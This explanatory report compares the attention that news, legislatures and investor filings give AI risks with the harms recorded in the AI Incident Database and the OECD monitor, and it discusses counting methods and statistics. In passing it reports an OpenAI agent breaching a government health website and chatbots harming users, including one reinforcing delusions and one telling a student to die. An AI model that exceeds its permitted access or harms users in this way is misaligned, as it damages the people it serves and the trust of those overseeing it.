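# Which AI Risks Get Public and Legislative Attention, and How That Compares with Recorded Harm

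## How AI incidents and attention to AI risks are counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) carries many risks, from wrongful arrests and voice-cloning fraud to mass unemployment and human extinction, and news outlets, the public and legislatures give some of them more attention than others. Some of the risks that draw attention have already hurt many people, while others have hurt few or remain forecasts. How well attention matches harm matters because legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff, and if they follow the headlines, they can neglect harms that are common but undramatic. A mismatch can still be justified, because a risk with no recorded victims may deserve a law if the harm would be very large or hard to reverse, and early attention may be the reason a harm stayed rare.

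Any comparison needs a count of attention and a count of harm. Both exist, and both are easy to misread.

### Terms and categories

Researchers measure a risk's salience, or how much attention it gets, by its share of news coverage, public concern or legislative activity. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure led to harm. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. In the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, harm includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human, labour or intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

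The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that began as a spreadsheet in 2018, uses a different definition. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts as an incident any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important causal part. An allegation is enough because the editors do not investigate whether a news report or a lawsuit has its facts right. Near harm includes cases where a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a caller with a cloned voice. A robot that senses its own fault and shuts down usually does not qualify, because the safeguard worked as designed. On a strict reading of the OECD definition, an interrupted scam would be at most a hazard because it did no harm. Yet in December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), an automated count of incidents and hazards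 in world news, listed as an incident a case in which bank staff and police in Taiwan had stopped an 81-year-old man from paying a romance scammer who used AI-generated pictures.

Comparing databases, news and laws also requires a common set of categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks that researchers extracted from a wide range of sources, groups risks into seven broad domains, which are defined on the *MIT* page of the AI Incident Database (AIID). Most of the examples below come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a list of entries newly added to the AIID. The examples about photographs in South Korea and jobs at Qantas come from the OECD's monitor. The examples are matched to domains for illustration.

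| Risk domain | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unequal treatment or performance across groups; harmful content | Character.AI chatbots reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual, violent and self-harm content |
| 2. Privacy and security | Leaks of private information; attacks on AI systems | A public procurement employee in South Korea uploaded face photographs of 189 committee members to ChatGPT |
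| 3. Misinformation | False information that AI systems produce without anyone meaning to deceive | The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed a bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, influence campaigns, cyberattacks, weapons | Scammers reportedly cloned a daughter's voice for a fake kidnapping call to a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area |
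| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, emotional dependence, loss of human agency | The AI model GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before he attempted suicide |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Job losses, concentration of power, resource use | Qantas planned to cut 850 jobs as it outsourced work and adopted AI |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Systems that fail, or that pursue goals in conflict with human ones | A Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it away |

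Similar harms can fall in different domains. Humiliating or sexual imagery falls in domain 4, under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", while child sexual abuse material is an example of toxic content in domain 1. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered video, image or audio recording that appears to show a real person. A surge in sexual deepfakes at schools could be counted in either domain, depending on how the coder reads each case.

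### From an event to an entry

Anyone can submit a source to the AIID through a web form. The source, usually a news article, becomes a "report" with its own title, author, date and text. An editor then asks whether it describes a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. To judge causation, Atherton and McGregor suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

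If the event is new, the editor creates an incident ID with a short neutral description and tags for the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system. If the event already has an ID, the editor adds the new report to it. Later lawsuits, recalls and regulators' findings about the same event also go under that ID, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance remains one incident however many articles and official notices follow. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used a March 2025 download of the database, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. The number of IDs is therefore closer to a count of events than the number of reports, which reflects the amount of coverage.

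Most submissions come from a small group of people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of those contributors send in an article after reading about an incident, rather than searching systematically. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of submitters, mostly current or former editors, had each supplied hundreds of reports.

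The OECD monitor has no human editor at the gate. Its published method, in use since November 2024, runs as follows.

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into "events". The monitor retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, such as "generative AI" or "facial recognition".
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, working from a summary of each event.
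3. The models then label every article in the event separately, from its text. If most of the articles point to a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model writes the title, summary, country, type of harm and other details from three articles, which the system picks by the standing of their outlets.
5. The system looks up the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

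The monitor can count the same event more than once because it gathers articles for only four days after the event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. A death, for example, may lead to a lawsuit months later and appear in articles about a wider trend the following year. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns.

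That helps explain why the two totals are so far apart. The AIID held just over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). It held 1,460 by spring 2026, and its IDs ran to 1618 by the end of July. The number of underlying reports that May was 6,173, the figure in the title of *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). The OECD monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, some 725 more than in mid-November, or roughly thirty more a day. Mengesha and colleagues broke down an earlier total of 14,530 and found that more than a third of the entries were hazards, which had not yet caused harm.

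### How reliably people and models classify incidents

A person or a model must then sort the entries into risk domains. An automated classification on the AI Incident Database site covers 988 incidents. It puts 283 under malicious use, 261 under system failures, 219 under discrimination and toxicity, 109 under misinformation and 76 under privacy and security. The other two domains together account for about 40.

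MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study of how far such figures can be trusted. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten AIID incidents and classified each incident independently. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31 on the severity of the harm ("fair" on the usual scale) and 0.56 on the risk level under the European Union's AI Act ("moderate"). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, and small disagreements lower the score less than large ones.

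The reviewers then resolved their differences, and the team tested eight language models against the resulting labels. On the seven risk domains, most models performed about as well as the human pair. On the EU risk level, four of the eight did worse than chance. After the team rewrote the instructions for that scale, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five scales in the study.

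Ten incidents are too few to support firm conclusions. A single reclassified case moves a score by ten percentage points, and a model that agreed with the reviewers on eight cases out of ten could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The team also refined its instructions on the same ten cases that it used for the final score. The comparison probably favors the models too, because two people who have discussed a case produce a more consistent label than either did alone, and that label is easier to agree with than another reviewer's first impression. A pilot of this size can expose a model that fails badly, but it cannot show whether a gap like 109 entries to 76 would remain after a careful recount by hand. Any ranking of domains by severity also relies on a scale on which two informed readers agreed only loosely.

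### Which harms reach the record

Classification errors affect only the events that enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass through to be included: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. In one of their examples, a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world penalises people in certain postcodes, and this event could fail at every filter.

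A discriminatory loan refusal must pass six filters to be counted as an AI incident. The applicant cannot see that similar people elsewhere got the loan, so nobody detects the harm. If she does suspect unfairness, she has to learn that a model made the decision. Someone then has to record the case and make the record public, although the lender has good reason not to and she cannot afford to sue. A contributor or a news-scanning system has to find the story, perhaps in a small outlet in a language the contributor cannot read. Finally, the case has to fit the definition of an incident. If a researcher proves a statistical gap between postcodes but cannot point to individual decisions, Atherton and McGregor would have editors file the study as an "issue" instead. A fatal self-driving car crash, with a regulator and news cameras at the scene, can pass all six filters in a day.

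Losses at each stage multiply. If every filter let through 80% of events, about 26% would reach the database, and if every filter let through half, fewer than 2% would. The easiest harms to record are sudden, novel and clearly about AI, with an articulate English-speaking victim and a consumer product that readers recognise. Algorithmic bias cases that reach court, and harms that academics rather than journalists uncover, have a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow, diffuse harms to poor or remote communities are the least likely to be recorded. Very common harms can also go unrecorded, because another case is no longer news once a harm is so widespread that a survey would find victims in every school.

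Mandatory reporting would get more incidents recorded, but it has barely begun. According to Mengesha and colleagues, writing in May 2026, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to authorities, but does not require those authorities to pool or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. In November 2026 Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that would require rapid incident reports, after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website.

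A single editor's choices can also shape the record. Between May and July 2026 the AIID added 148 incident IDs. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, then searched the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases that foreign outlets had ignored. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Fourteen of them are classed as political and civic influence operations, a category that has 25 entries and ranks second in the batch. Without the Kosovo entries it would have 11, level with chatbot harms and well behind errors in legal and other formal records. Atherton acknowledges that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched. The search recorded real events that had received little attention, and it suggests that similar searches would find clusters in many other countries.

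Some incidents are entered years after they happen, which also distorts the counts. The same summer batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an investment scam dated January 2020, so a chart of entries by date added would count both under 2026.

### From counts to rates

Even a stable and well-sorted count would not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Three quantities sit inside it:

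recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of being recorded

Exposure is the amount of use or contact that creates an opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. A hypothetical delivery-robot service shows how the three can diverge.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 10 million | 30 million |
| Harmful events per million trips | 20 | 10 |
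| Harmful events in all | 200 | 300 |
| Chance that the database records one | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 100 |

The count of reported incidents doubles even though each trip is half as dangerous as before. More people are harmed because the service has tripled in size, and the rest of the increase comes from reporters paying closer attention. A company could truthfully cite the second row of the table, and a victims' group could truthfully cite the third. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbot conversations about self-harm followed much the same pattern between 2024 and 2025, with harmful conversations rising in number but falling as a share of all conversations.

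The proposed remedy is to ask a narrower question, in the form "among these people or systems that face this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events per year?", and to estimate harm and exposure separately. Trends in recorded events are more reliable than totals. If the chance of an event being recorded stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels out when an analyst divides one year's count by the other's, so even a database that misses 95% of events will show whether they are rising or falling. But that chance changes when a risk has just become famous.

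*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to real data for frontier AI. Its incident index averages AIID entries, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and its usage index averages user numbers, messages, computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose to about 3.8 times their starting level and usage to about 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The series has only three annual points, and the lead author works for a company that insures AI. A more serious problem is that the last term of the identity, the share of incidents recorded, may also have fallen, since Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists increasingly pass over routine AI failures. That share would have had to drop about fivefold to explain the whole decline, which seems a lot in two years, particularly since lawsuits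 and company disclosures do not depend on the press in the same way. Use probably did become safer, but how much safer is unknown.

### Counting attention

Measures of attention also have limits. The number of bills introduced is a fair measure of legislators' interest but says little about their commitment, because introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills never become law. Legislators in different states copy one another's text, so one idea can appear dozens of times. A keyword search will include bills that promote AI or mention it only in passing.

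A count of AI laws includes only what legislators could agree to pass. It leaves out agency rules, court decisions, and older statutes on fraud, discrimination or product safety that already cover an AI harm. It also favours risks that can be regulated without organised opposition, since a ban that no industry resists will pass sooner than a duty that a large industry opposes.

Article counts measure what outlets publish, not what people read or believe. One wire story printed in two hundred newspapers can count two hundred times, and an article that ridicules a risk counts as much as one that warns of it. Totals also mislead because coverage of AI as a whole keeps growing. According to the OECD, incidents seem to be getting more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Shares are therefore a better measure of salience than totals. Surveys measure public opinion most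 directly, though the answers depend on which risks the pollster listed.

### The circularity problem

Both main AI incident databases draw mainly on news reports, so comparing each risk's share of news coverage with its share of recorded incidents partly compares news coverage with itself.

Suppose two kinds of AI harm each affect 1,000 people in a year, and journalists cover one in ten cases of the first and one in a hundred of the second. A database built from news reports will list about 100 incidents of the first and 10 of the second, and there will also be more articles about the first. An analyst who compares incidents with articles would conclude that attention tracks harm closely, even though the two harms were equally common.

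Hazard counts are tied even more closely to news coverage than incident counts, because some hazard entries only record somebody talking about a risk. In the first days of December 2026, the OECD monitor logged as hazards a speech about catastrophic AI risks by the head of the British intelligence service MI6, a warning of human extinction from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and an appeal by Bill Gates to the US Congress. A month earlier, it had logged a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI might eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Comparing hazard counts with news coverage therefore comes close to counting the same articles twice, so incident counts are the safer choice. The OECD also uses its data to measure attention. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the entries into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage rises,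 falls or comes and goes.

Agreement between news coverage and a news-based incident database is weak evidence that attention matches harm, because their shared sources would make them agree anyway. Disagreement can be more informative, because if a risk gets heavy news coverage but has few recorded incidents, a lack of coverage cannot explain the low count. The harm may still lie in the future, or may not occur as single events.

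A firmer test needs a measure that does not rely on news reports, such as victim surveys, complaint statistics, hospital or court records, or legally required filings. These have faults too. Victims forget or stay silent, and complaints come from people who know where to complain. Trout and colleagues point out that a company that invests more in detecting abuse will report more of it. For many harms, no such measure exists. Driverless cars offer one of the better tests, because American regulators require companies to file crash reports whether or not journalists hear of the crash.

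## News coverage, public concern, laws and recorded incidents side by side

Most AI risks rank in much the same order by news coverage as by recorded incidents. The one large exception is socioeconomic harms, such as job losses, inequality and environmental damage, which get more news coverage than any other domain but make up under 2% of recorded incidents. American lawmakers' priorities don't closely match either ranking. Nearly half of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 concern deepfakes, while federal documents focus on the security and reliability of AI systems. How much can be concluded from these patterns depends on how researchers produced each count.

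### News coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted news articles into the seven domains of the MIT repository. They searched GDELT, a database that indexes online news around the world, for 40 AI-related keywords. The search covered English-language outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa from January 2022 to October 2024. After removing press-release sites and aggregators, they had 178,172 links, but they could download only 31,252 of the articles (17.5%) because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

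The researchers then used the language model GPT-4o to classify the articles. It identified 20,935 that described some effect of an AI system, summarised every negative effect, and assigned each summary to a domain. This produced 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles, about three per article. To check the domain assignments, the researchers labelled 300 summaries by hand. The model's average F1 score, which penalises missed and false cases and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90. Its lowest score was 0.76, for human-computer interaction.

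Across the six countries, 36% of the articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms and 33% covered malicious use. Discrimination and toxicity came next at 20%, followed by system failures and misinformation at 19% each and privacy and security at 15%. Human-computer interaction had the smallest share, at 9%. The shares add up to more than 100% because an article counts once in each domain it covers.

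Socioeconomic harms rank first mostly because of American coverage. US outlets supplied 64% of the articles, and 37% of theirs covered socioeconomic harms, against 31% for malicious use. Malicious use came first in the UK, India, Australia and Israel. Only South Africa, with 206 articles, shared the American order. If every country counts equally, malicious use leads by 35.0% to 34.6%. The choice of outlets may matter too. Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC supplied 30% of the American articles, and business outlets have reason to write about jobs and markets. The mix of subjects also varies with an outlet's politics. Nobody knows whether the 82% of articles missing because of paywalls had the same mix.

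The ranking also depends on the categories used. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied a different set of six categories to 16,312 articles from 27 countries. A broad group of "societal risks" came first and environmental risks came last. The MIT scheme puts jobs, inequality, data centres' energy use and competition between AI developers into a single domain, so that domain can lead the news even if journalists write little about the environment.

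Both studies describe one period as a whole. The OECD's February 2026 study covers change over time in 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. A theme's share of events may fall even as its number of events grows. If a theme goes from 10 of 100 events in one year to 15 of 300 in the next, its count rises by half while its share falls from 10% to 5%.

The same distinction applies to AI incidents as a whole. In a conference talk in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all the AI-related events its system detects was stable. The monitor's website, however, describes that share as falling.

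### Public concern

Researchers often treat news coverage as a guide to what worries the public. Agenda-setting theory, which McCombs and Shaw proposed in 1972, holds that people come to see an issue as important when the media cover it heavily. In their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues expect coverage to matter especially for AI because ordinary people have little personal experience of AI. That reason is weaker now that so many people use chatbots.

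A risk's share of news coverage does not measure how much the public worries about it. Someone who has taken a call from a scammer with a cloned voice may worry about fraud without reading about it, and someone who has read fifty articles about job losses may still feel secure at work. Surveys can rank risks by concern, but they do not give shares of attention, because a respondent can be very worried about all seven domains at once. The ranking also depends on the wording. For example, "losing your job to AI" and "concentration of power" both belong to the socioeconomic domain but would probably draw quite different answers. The comparison by domain further down has no column for public opinion, and its news column is not a substitute for one.

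### Laws

*How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, compared with 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. Legislative attention therefore rose much more when measured by bills, which nearly doubled, than by laws, which rose by less than half. The number of laws as a share of bills fell from 16% to 12%. Deepfakes were the subject of 67 of the 144 laws, or 47%. Only 28 laws put duties on private companies, and most of those dealt with a particular industry or use.

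New York University's Center on Technology Policy keeps a separate count. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by its director, Brennen (2026), lists 159 AI laws for 2025 and, separately, 37 on data centres. By 1 July 2026, the states had passed 109 AI laws and 28 on data centres, compared with 121 and 27 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed an AI law fell from 39 to 29.

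NYU's and MultiState's totals for the same year differ by 15 laws, or about 10%, and neither organisation explains what it counts as an AI law. They may differ on whether to include laws that mention AI only in passing, or budget items that pay for AI projects. Including data centres raises NYU's total to 196, more than a third above MultiState's. A small change from one year to the next in either series may therefore mean little. The share of deepfake laws would remain large under a different definition, since 67 laws would still be 42% of NYU's 159.

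The number of laws about a risk also depends on things other than concern about it. Brennen thinks that federal efforts to block state AI laws may have discouraged some states from passing them in 2026 and steered others towards child safety and data centres, which a presidential order of December 2025 had named as areas where the federal government should leave state law alone. A law on a subject also doesn't always show worry about it. For 15 years, according to Brennen, state laws on data centres did little except grant tax incentives, and restrictions began to appear only in 2025.

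Neither counter sorts laws by risk domain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative does so for more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents in AGORA, an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. It used a language model to rate how fully each document covers each of the 24 narrower risks that make up the seven domains. The most documents cover security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency. The fewest cover environmental harm, concentration of power, the devaluation of human work, interactions between multiple AI agents, and the welfare of AI systems.

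Most documents in the archive are American, and most of those are federal, so the map shows little about Europe or Asia. Many of the documents are proposals that never became law. The model also tended to mark a risk as covered wherever a document used governance language. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model misapplied the category "governance failure", which means rules that do not keep pace with AI, and that readers should disregard the category's high rank.

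*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) separates passing mentions from detailed treatment in the archive's 684 US federal documents dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. Security flaws appear in 332 documents (49%), and 73 set out specific measures. Inequality and worse employment appear in 36 documents, seven of which cover them in detail. Environmental harm appears in 38, two of which cover it in detail. Sixteen documents mention the devaluation of human work, but none of them proposes a specific measure. Jobs and the environment therefore get little federal attention, although they belong to the domain that leads American news coverage.

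Hung and colleagues suggest that questions of distribution are harder to agree on and, unlike privacy and cybersecurity, do not fit an established regulatory category. Another explanation is that AGORA leaves out most general laws, and employment, environmental and banking law may already cover some of these harms.

The same caution applies to a comparison with expert opinion. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors are to each of the 24 risks. The median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the risks. In every risk domain, fewer than 30% of the federal documents mention finance, while more than half mention public administration. The experts considered public administration less vulnerable to most risks. But banks are already heavily regulated, and governments write many AI documents to manage their own use of AI.

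### Recorded incidents

MIT's tracker held 1,498 incidents from the AIID on 10 June 2026, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026). Malicious use accounted for 567 of them (38%), system failures for 314 (21%), discrimination and toxicity for 243 (16%), misinformation for 196 (13%), and privacy and security for 112 (7%). Human-computer interaction accounted for 42, and socioeconomic and environmental harms for 24.

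The gap in recorded incidents between malicious use and the other domains has widened. In the older classification of 988 incidents, malicious use had 283 and system failures had 261. The 2026 total is 510 incidents higher, and malicious use accounts for 284 of these (56%), while system failures account for 53 (10%). This subtraction assumes that the older entries kept their labels, but some may not have, because the MIT team has revised its classifier. In a snapshot taken between these two classifications, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 57% of incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% of all incidents.

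Most of the rise comes from the category "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", which also includes sexual imagery, blackmail and academic cheating. It accounted for 329 of the 426 malicious-use incidents in that snapshot, and its share of all incidents grew every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The share for unreliable performance fell over the same years. TIME reported in an article on the tracker that incidents involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022. In 2025, reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell, while reports of harmful interactions between people and chatbots rose.

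Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. Reports of these incidents may have increased partly because they are easy to document, since the fake video or image can itself serve as evidence. The harm has probably grown too, but the tracker's data are not enough to separate the two effects.

The mix also depends on who collects the incidents. In *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset that draws on news articles and uses MIT's categories, the largest categories are unreliable performance (20% of incidents), the combined category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18%), and fraud (12%). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows very few cyberattacks among the AIID's recent malicious-use incidents. AI-assisted cyberattacks therefore appear common in one collection and rare in the other, even though both use similar sources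 and the same categories.

The tracker shows no more than three incidents of socioeconomic and environmental harm in any year from 2015 to 2025. Few such harms meet the AIID's requirement of a specific event and an identifiable AI system. A slow fall in the hiring of junior staff, for example, is not a specific event, and a rise in electricity prices near a group of data centres can't be attributed to a single AI system.

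### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks from AI. They can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies' warnings about AI match the harms that later occur.

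They merged the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third public database, AIAAIC, into a list of 9,001 incidents. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. They used language models to assign each incident and each warning about AI to one of the 24 risks in the MIT repository. For 1,901 incidents, the companies had filings from both before and after the event, so the two could be compared.

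| Did the company's filings warn of that type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44% |
| Only after | 99 | 5% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50% |

Two incidents involving Alphabet in November 2024 illustrate the first and last rows. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet warned of that type of risk in its annual reports both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and neither report contained a warning about that type of risk.

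Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as damage to democratic processes, the information ecosystem or the distribution of power. They attribute the difference to the legal test for disclosure, which is based on what matters to investors. A faulty product leads to lawsuits and lost sales, whereas damage to public debate affects everyone and rarely costs the company anything. By contrast, 19% of federal documents mention disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns.

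The 50% figure depends on how closely a warning must match the incident. If any warning in the same broad domain counts, 42% of the incidents have none, and if any warning of AI harm counts, 26% have none. A stricter test would leave more incidents without a warning, because almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

Journalists do not write the filings, so comparing filings with incidents is less circular than comparing articles with incidents, although the incident records still come largely from news reports. The filings may become less informative as more companies add standard warnings about AI. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Cybersecurity warnings became less informative in a similar way. Before the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies' warnings were associated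 with later breaches. After the guidance, companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were much exposed to it, and the association weakened.

### The counts by risk domain

The table below compares the six-country news sample, the 684 federal documents and the 1,498 AIID incidents. A federal document can mention several risks, so adding up the counts for each risk would count some documents more than once. The federal column therefore shows only the most frequently mentioned risk in each domain.

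| Risk domain | Share of news articles | Most-mentioned risk in federal documents | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | Unfair discrimination, 13% | 16% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 15% | Security flaws in AI systems, 49% | 7% |
| 3. Misinformation | 19% | False or misleading information, 13% | 13% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | Fraud or cyberattacks, 23% | 38% |
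| 5. Human-computer interaction | 9% | Overreliance and unsafe use, 12% | 3% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36% | Governance failure, 39% (inequality and jobs, 5%) | 2% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | Unreliable performance, 38% | 21% |

The columns use different units, so figures can be safely compared only within a column. For example, the news shares add up to about 152%, while the incident shares add up to 100%. The entry for domain 4 is vague because Hung and colleagues' appendix gives the definition of cyberattacks and weapons under the name "fraud", and vice versa, so it is unclear which of the two appears in 23% of the documents.

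Security flaws appear in almost half of the federal documents, although the whole privacy and security domain accounts for only 7% of incidents. Cybersecurity regulation was well established before the current generation of AI, so officials could extend existing rules to cover AI. Companies also have reasons to keep breaches quiet, which would lower the number of recorded incidents.

Human-computer interaction ranks last in the news and in the federal documents, and next to last among incidents. The dates of the data partly explain its low rank. The news sample ends in October 2024, and by 2026 companion chatbots had become the most active subject of state AI legislation, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws by 1 July. The domain might rank quite differently in a sample of articles from 2026.

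The MIT AI Risk Initiative estimates that 5% of AIID incidents involve uses of AI that the EU's AI Act prohibits and 26% involve uses that it classes as high-risk. More than two-thirds would therefore fall outside the Act's two strictest tiers, although ordinary criminal law already covers much of the fraud that is common in the database. The estimate is rough, since an earlier snapshot put 3% and 35% in the same tiers, and language models agreed with human reviewers less on this scale than on any other.

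### How closely news and incidents agree

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For n items, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The calculation below, which is original to this report, ranks the seven domains by the number of articles in the six-country sample and by the number of AIID incidents in June 2026.

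| Risk domain | Articles | News rank | Incidents | Incident rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 4,477 | 1 | 24 | 7 | −6 | 36 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4,099 | 2 | 567 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 2,494 | 3 | 243 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 2,366 | 4 | 314 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Misinformation | 2,359 | 5 | 196 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
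| Privacy and security | 1,850 | 6 | 112 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-computer interaction | 1,150 | 7 | 42 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | | | 44 |

ρ = 1 − (6 × 44) / (7 × 48) = 1 − 264/336 = 0.21

Socioeconomic harms contribute 36 of the 44 points in the sum of d². Without them, the two rankings of the remaining six domains differ only in that discrimination and system failures swap places. The sum of d² falls to 2, and ρ rises to 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

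Seven items are too few for a firm conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, about a third of random orderings would still produce a correlation of 0.21 or more. The correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Small changes also affect the correlation. System failures lead misinformation by seven articles, and swapping their ranks lowers the correlation to 0.14. Giving each country equal weight raises it to 0.36. The different dates of the two samples matter less, because the older classification of 988 incidents has the same top five domains in the same order.

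The correlation of 0.94 deserves even more caution, because dropping the worst-fitting item after seeing the result will nearly always improve a correlation. Both rankings also rely on news reports, which makes them more alike, and Allaham and colleagues took nine of their 40 search keywords from articles in the AIID.

The mismatch over socioeconomic harms is harder to dismiss as a lack of news coverage, because the domain has more than 4,000 articles. It still does not show that few people have lost jobs to AI, which would have to be checked against employment statistics.

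## Driverless cars

Driverless-car crash reports are the best available check on a news-based record of AI harm. California has required them since 2014 from companies that test on its public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required them since 2021. California also collects the miles driven in testing, so researchers can estimate crashes per mile as well as count crashes.

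### Attention since 2018

In 2012, before autonomous cars had killed anyone, California passed a law letting companies test them with a driver on board. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber suspended testing within nine days, regulators in several states opened investigations, and the whole industry pulled back. California's first rules for testing without a driver still took effect on 2 April 2018, about two weeks after the death.

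The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the next crisis, which involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, days after Cruise was approved to run a paid 24-hour service in San Francisco, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) persuaded the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

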